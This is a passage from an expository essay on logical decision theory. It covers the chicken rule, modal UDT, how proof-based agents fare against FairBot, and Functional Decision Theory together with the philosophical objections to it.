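Benson-Tilsen later extended this to a much wider class of agents. These agents can use the oracle's answers about what each action yields in any way, as long as they reach a decision whatever the answers are. Suppose infinitely many utilities are possible and such an agent does as well as possible in every world that is just a table of actions and payoffs. Then it must play chicken against each action in turn and otherwise take the action with the highest proved utility. The proof doesn't carry over to worlds with several such agents, where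 PA may be unable to prove what any action leads to.

Slepnev's later version, modal UDT, has no separate chicken rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that PA proves will lead to the current outcome. If it finds no such action, it takes a default one. The chicken rule is implicit because if PA proved that the agent won't take action a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take a, contradicting PA's soundness, unless it had already found a proof that another action leads to the best outcome. Spurious proofs can exist, but they do no harm in worlds where PA can prove the true outcomes.

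The name comes from provability logic, a modal logic that treats □ as an operator and leaves out the details of arithmetic. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate an agent and its world into formulas of this logic. The formulas have a unique solution, which an ordinary computer can calculate. So although nobody can build the oracle agent, a program can work out what it would do when there are finitely many actions and outcomes.

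Fallenstein and others proved that modal UDT gets the best available outcome in any world where the outcome provably depends only on the action, provided it may add a suitable true axiom to PA. In the first version of the proof, the axiom specified which action led to which outcome, which gives the agent most of the answer. Axioms about consistency later turned out to be enough. The right axiom still varies with the world, and no fixed agent does best in every world, since for any agent one can construct a world that rewards only agents that act differently.

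This guarantee covers worlds that run the agent and base the outcome on its action, but it fails for worlds that predict the agent by proof. Suppose one world gives a reward only if PA proves that the agent takes action a, and another only if PA proves that it takes b. No modal agent of this kind gets the reward in both. If PA were inconsistent, all the agent's proof searches would succeed, and it would take the same action in both worlds. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the agent acts differently in the two.

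### What the rule costs against FairBot

FairBot predicts its opponent's action by proof, and the chicken rule prevents the proof system FairBot uses from proving what an agent will do. Let A be the chicken-rule agent with an oracle for PA, and suppose PA proves that A cooperates with FairBot.

1. PA then also proves that A does not defect.
2. By the chicken rule, A defects.
3. PA has proved a falsehood, which a sound system cannot do.

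The rule could make A cooperate at step 2 only if PA also proved that A doesn't cooperate, which would make PA inconsistent. So there is no proof that A cooperates. FairBot and PrudentBot both require one to cooperate, so they defect.

A can't work out a good reply either. To assign a value to each of its two actions, it has to prove how FairBot responds to each. PA can't prove that FairBot defects in both cases, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. If PA proved any other pair of responses, FairBot would supposedly cooperate in at least one case. A would then pick an action that is supposedly met with cooperation, since payoffs of 2 and 3 both beat 0 and 1. But FairBot actually defects, so PA would have proved something false. A therefore gives up at step 2 of its procedure. If its designer adds defection as a default, both players earn 1, whereas two FairBots would have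 earned 2 each.

Modal UDT has the same difficulty. If it could prove that it cooperates, it could also prove "if I defect, I get 3". Since 3 is the best outcome on its list, it would defect.

FairBot still defects against A if it searches for proofs in PA+1, or in any other sound system T that extends PA and whose proofs a computer can check. Suppose T proves that A cooperates. This proof doesn't trigger the chicken rule, which reacts only to proofs in PA. But PA can check the proof, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates. A then knows that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3, so it defects. That would make T's theorem false, which is impossible because T is sound, so FairBot finds no proof and defects.

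In this second argument, A defects because it compares payoffs correctly, not because of the chicken rule. Once PA has proved that FairBot will cooperate, A treats FairBot like a program that cooperates with everyone. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* reports a related failure. Its agent uses a stronger proof system for each successive search, and the predictor's system is stronger than all of them. Even so, the predictor fails to foresee the agent's action in one simple world, and in another the agent earns less than a program that always takes the same action.

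A spurious proof could have produced cooperation. Suppose one of Benson-Tilsen's agents lacks the chicken rule and first checks whether cooperating yields 2 and whether defecting yields 0. If PA proves that this agent cooperates, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates, so the agent records 2 for cooperating. It records 0 for defecting, because "if I defect, I get 0" is vacuously true, and it therefore cooperates. PA can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent cooperates, and both players earn 2. The agent cooperates because it undervalues defection, the same kind of error that cost it $5 in the earlier problem, and the chicken rule prevents the error in both cases.

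### Objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen, whose results favour the rule, still calls it unappealing because the agent deliberately sabotages its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether a UDT agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own source code. The rule is hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The obvious analogue is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

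A variant of the five-and-ten problem exposes a worse fault. Taking the five always yields $5, and taking the ten yields $10, or nothing if PA proves that the agent won't take it. If PA is sound, an agent that takes the ten will get $10. But PA can prove, using Löb's theorem, that the chicken-rule agent takes the ten only if PA proves that it doesn't. So PA proves that if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing, and the agent takes the five. The chicken rule guarantees that PA can't rule out either action, but only by giving each a far-fetched way to happen, and the agent then judges the action by its result in that case. The payoff here depends on what PA proves about the agent, so Benson-Tilsen's theorems don't cover this problem.

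### The same problem without proofs

EDT, which uses probabilities instead of proofs, has a similar problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, the probability of any outcome given that action is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

A little uncertainty lets the agent complete the calculation, but the answer can still be unreasonable. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays had struck its hardware. Given that it takes that action, it should conclude that it is damaged and must pay a large sum to be reset, so the best action looks bad. Demski and Garrabrant use a similar case, and add that an agent only 95% sure of being in a five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents a theory of learning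 agents that accepts this kind of inference. In that theory, an agent that considers an action to which its policy gives zero probability deduces that it must be in a different universe from the actual one.

Slepnev replied to readers who suggested using randomness that it causes a further difficulty when an agent has several copies. If all the copies share one source of randomness, the designer has in effect told the agent where its copies are. If each copy has its own source, the agent learns nothing about the others from a random change in one, and must again work out what follows logically from its choice.

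An agent could instead try every action occasionally and learn from the results. Demski and Garrabrant think this works in many cases, provided the agent can't predict when it is about to experiment. But the agent learns only what happens when it takes an action that nobody expects. Their example is an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might not foresee a rare, random theft, which could then be profitable, but would reject an applicant with a settled policy of stealing.

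## How much of this is in "Functional Decision Theory" (2017)?

Very little of it appears by name. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) never mentions FairBot, Löb's theorem or program equilibrium, and it doesn't cite the 2014 FairBot paper, although Yudkowsky was one of that paper's six authors. It does address the same problem, in which an opponent's move depends on yours without your causing it, and it also concludes that cooperating can be rational, but it reaches that conclusion without proving anything about the opponent.

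### Who influenced whom

The influence ran first from decision theory to FairBot. Barasz and colleagues, who developed their programs at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, wrote that alternatives to CDT and EDT had inspired the work. They cited Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) and a 2013 MIRI report by Alex Altair. Yudkowsky and Soares also list Drescher among the forerunners of FDT, along with Dai's 2009 post and Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010).

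Influence in the other direction is harder to trace. The clearest link is a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, which describes two ways to make UDT precise. One is to search for proofs, as Slepnev's agents do. The other is to draw a graph of everything that depends on the agent's algorithm, which requires recognizing every copy of that algorithm, even one written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. In a footnote, Soares and Fallenstein add that "something vaguely similar" had proved possible in restricted cases, and cite a workshop version of the FairBot paper. Yudkowsky and Soares based FDT on the graph and left out the proof search. They do cite the 2015 paper, but for two blackmail problems and for the argument that a CDT agent would choose to stop using CDT.

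### Two calculators

If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048, and one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, both depend on it, so if its output were different, the difference would show in both.

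Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator shows, she would have written something else had the result been different. A coincidence is not subjunctive dependence. For example, if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

When an FDT agent considers a different action, it imagines changes only in what depends on the output of its decision function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses a model of the agent, so the prediction depends on that output and the agent takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. The lesion doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so an FDT agent who enjoys smoking smokes. A simple EDT agent abstains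 because smoking is evidence of the lesion.

### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares define the theory as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and V is utility. The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent does this for each action a and picks the action with the highest expected utility.

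The formula for CDT is almost the same, but it sets a variable for the physical act and conditions on the observation x. In FDT, x instead determines which variable the agent sets, namely the output of its function on x. The authors prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, as UDT does, but they leave it out because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in some dilemmas with several agents.

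The first example in "Functional Decision Theory" is a Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. As before, a CDT agent defects. In an FDT agent's graph, one variable determines both moves. Setting it to "cooperate" yields $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" yields $1,000, so the agent cooperates. The superrational argument depends on this comparison between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which CDT doesn't allow.

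The twin need not be perfect. Suppose the two moves match with probability q:

- Cooperating is worth 1,000,000q.
- Defecting is worth 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q), or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q.

Cooperating is better when q, the probability that the twins' moves match, is above 0.5005. EDT gives the same threshold, but an FDT agent can use this calculation only if the moves match because the twins' decisions are dependent. If they match 90% of the time by coincidence, the FDT agent treats the other twin's move as fixed and defects.

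With these payoffs, cooperating can be the better choice even if the twin's move depends only slightly on your decision function. Suppose the twin runs your function with probability r and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The moves then match with probability (1 + r)/2, and cooperating earns an expected 1,000,000r − 1,000 dollars more than defecting, so it is better whenever r is above one in a thousand.

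### What resembles FairBot

An FDT agent's model contains a variable for the output of the function that is using the model. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that quining makes this self-reference harmless. FairBot also uses quining to refer to its own code. An agent can have a variable for its output without yet knowing the value, just as FairBot can search for proofs about a game it is still playing.

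Newcomb's predictor resembles FairBot too. Both examine the agent, work out what it will do, and reward it for the right choice. "Functional Decision Theory" predicts that computer programs will often face such dilemmas, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict.

The ten-voter example in "Functional Decision Theory" comes closest to Löbian cooperation. Each voter can pay $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and gets $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If everyone knows that the whole group follows CDT, nobody votes unless they expect the other nine to. FDT agents recognise that their decisions depend on the same reasoning, so they vote and each gains $999,000. Ten programs could do this without assuming that they reason alike. If each votes whenever PA proves that the other nine will vote, the FairBot argument also works with ten statements instead of two, so all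 ten vote.

FairBot starts with its opponent's source code and has to establish the link between the players by proving what the opponent will do. An FDT agent starts with a graph that already includes this link, because it shows what depends on the agent's output.

### FDT against FairBot

Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss this match against FairBot, but their formula determines the agent's move once someone supplies a graph. The graph needs an arrow from the agent's output to the statement "PA proves that this output is C", and another from that statement to FairBot's move. With the usual payoffs, setting the output to C then yields 2 and setting it to D yields 1, so the agent cooperates. The calculation is finite, so PA can verify its result. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so both players earn 2.

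If the graph lacks the first arrow, FairBot's probability of cooperating is some fixed p. The agent then expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. PA can verify this calculation too, so FairBot finds no proof that the agent cooperates, and both players earn 1. If the agent had set p to 0, its forecast was right. Each graph correctly predicts the game that results from using it, and the two differ only in what would have happened after the other move, so the agent can't learn which graph to use by watching the game.

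There is still a good reason to draw the arrow. If a program halts when it plays against FairBot, PA can prove which move it makes. So among programs that halt, FairBot cooperates with exactly those that cooperate with it. A designer choosing which of these programs to submit can compare them without imagining anything impossible.

The agent can't so easily take the designer's view. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor has examined the function the agent actually has. To keep the prediction accurate, the agent must still imagine its actual function giving an output that it doesn't give.

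Against a program that always cooperates, the graph must have no arrow from the agent's output to the opponent's move. The agent then defects and gains the point that FairBot gives up by cooperating. Barasz and colleagues defend defecting with a deliberately silly example in which someone with a cold is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, and the patient would cooperate by going out and infecting friends, which nobody thinks the patient should do.

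The table uses the usual payoffs. The opponent in the last row, an example from Soares and Fallenstein, copies the agent's move 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite.

| Opponent | What the graph must contain | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | One output determines both moves | 2 | 1 | cooperates |
| FairBot | A path from the output, through provability, to FairBot's move | 2 | 1 | cooperates |
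| Program that always cooperates | No path to the opponent's move | 2 | 3 | defects |
| 80% copier | A path, plus a random variable | 1.6 | 1.4 | cooperates |

The FDT agent does better against FairBot than the chicken-rule agent did because it is given FairBot's responses, which the chicken-rule agent had to prove.

### Where the graph comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to construct the graph that FDT needs, so they require it as an input. They would have preferred to use a "true" operator, which would take a logical statement and update the agent's beliefs to a scenario where that statement holds, but they write that "it's not clear how to define" one. Pearl had explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for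 FDT and aren't sure that Pearl's framework can solve it.

An FDT agent avoids spurious proofs because it uses a graph instead of searching for proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, it sets its output in the graph to "take the ten", follows the arrow to the payoff and finds $10. But whoever draws the arrows has to decide which of the many statements beginning "if the agent took the ten" should guide the agent's choice, and proof-based UDT was an attempt to answer that question.

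Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* shows what happens without an answer. In its example, a program always outputs Low, in a world where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1, and proof-based UDT has to find the program's best action. PA proves that the program doesn't output Medium, so it also proves "if the program outputs Medium, the program gets 3". If UDT checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium. A correct graph would give High, but only because its author already knew what each action was worth.

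### Can an agent suppose the impossible?

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, raises much the same difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. Levinstein and Soares later published a peer-reviewed account of FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), in the *Journal of Philosophy*. It also relies on subjunctive dependence.

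If a function outputs C, then "it outputs D" is mathematically false. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. Schwarz argues that FDT is doomed if its suppositions work this way. It would then follow that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

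He adds that the agent's revised beliefs wouldn't obey the laws of probability, because the agent would stay certain of basic arithmetic while also accepting something that arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear whether FDT would still give the same answers to other problems if it had given a different answer to this one.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already replied that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either the claim or its negation is probably contradictory. Soares and Fallenstein add that people can imagine how internet security would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose answers can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. This claim about security would still seem sensible after a proof that P and NP differ. These examples suggest that some impossible suppositions are better than others, but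 they don't give a rule for telling which. The twin prime example also depends on not knowing the answer, whereas an FDT agent may be able to foresee its own choice.

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thinks logical induction answers part of the objection about probability. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. He concedes that so far it has produced something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to what FDT needs. He also argued that CDT must face the same problem because physics is ultimately mathematics, but later withdrew that argument.

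### Does FDT do better?

Demski made these points in reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, whose post *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) was still drawing responses in July 2026. MacAskill's best-known example is Bomb. You see a bomb in the left box and can pay $100 to take the right box instead. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has left a note saying she put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. FDT recommends the left box, because an agent who takes it almost never finds a bomb there. MacAskill thinks no acceptable theory can recommend a choice that the agent knows will kill it. Demski replies that taking the left box is the best policy judged before the prediction, and that objecting afterwards is like complaining about a good bet that lost.

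Schwarz has the same complaint about FDT's refusal to pay a blackmailer one dollar to avoid ruin. Both cases depend on whether an agent should ignore what it has observed, so they aren't relevant to the twin dilemma, where neither player observes anything before choosing. Schwarz thinks defecting is rational in the twin dilemma. He would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others. With the usual payoffs, an agent that values the other player's payoff as much as its own gains a point by cooperating, whatever the other player does, but it is then no longer playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

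Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, but they can't define fairness precisely. Schwarz doubts that anyone can do so without assuming FDT, since a CDT defender will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair. Barasz and colleagues met a similar obstacle in looking for a best program, since for any program there is a possible opponent that defects only against it. Demski proposes judging a policy by its expected utility at the outset, but he says that this leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about logic, both of which arise when two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma.

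### Is there a fact about who computes what?

MacAskill's deepest objection is to subjunctive dependence itself. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same algorithm if it means "positive". MacAskill holds that no fact beyond such interpretations settles which algorithm a physical process runs. In that case, whether a predictor has run your algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, depends on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor's output. A loose enough interpretation might find your algorithm in some part of the US economy, which would then have to change along with your decision.

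One commenter answers that the two calculators are equivalent up to a change of notation, and that the problem determines which notation matters. If the predictor's simulation outputs "deux boîtes", the predictor leaves the box empty, so that output corresponds to taking two boxes. Demski says he needs facts about computation anyway, for instance to say which physical systems have experiences. He agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude the economy example, and considers this one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

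MacAskill also objects that FDT's recommendation can change abruptly. If a mere physical process fills the boxes, FDT recommends taking both. As the process gradually becomes more like a predictor, FDT at some point switches to recommending one. Demski replies that any theory that picks the best option will switch when a different option becomes best. This reply works if dependence comes in degrees, because the advantage of cooperating in the twin dilemma then grows smoothly with r and passes zero when r is one in a thousand. If dependence is all or nothing, the advantage jumps, and the reply fails.

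Program games largely avoid the question of which function each player computes. The rules fix which output counts as cooperating, so a change of notation makes no difference. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, whether or not the opponent computes the same function, so it can cooperate with CIMCIC, a program with a different rule. But this works only because each player receives the other's source code in a language whose meaning everyone has already agreed on. A person facing a predictor has no such code to read, and MacAskill objects that nothing in the physical world determines what that code would be.
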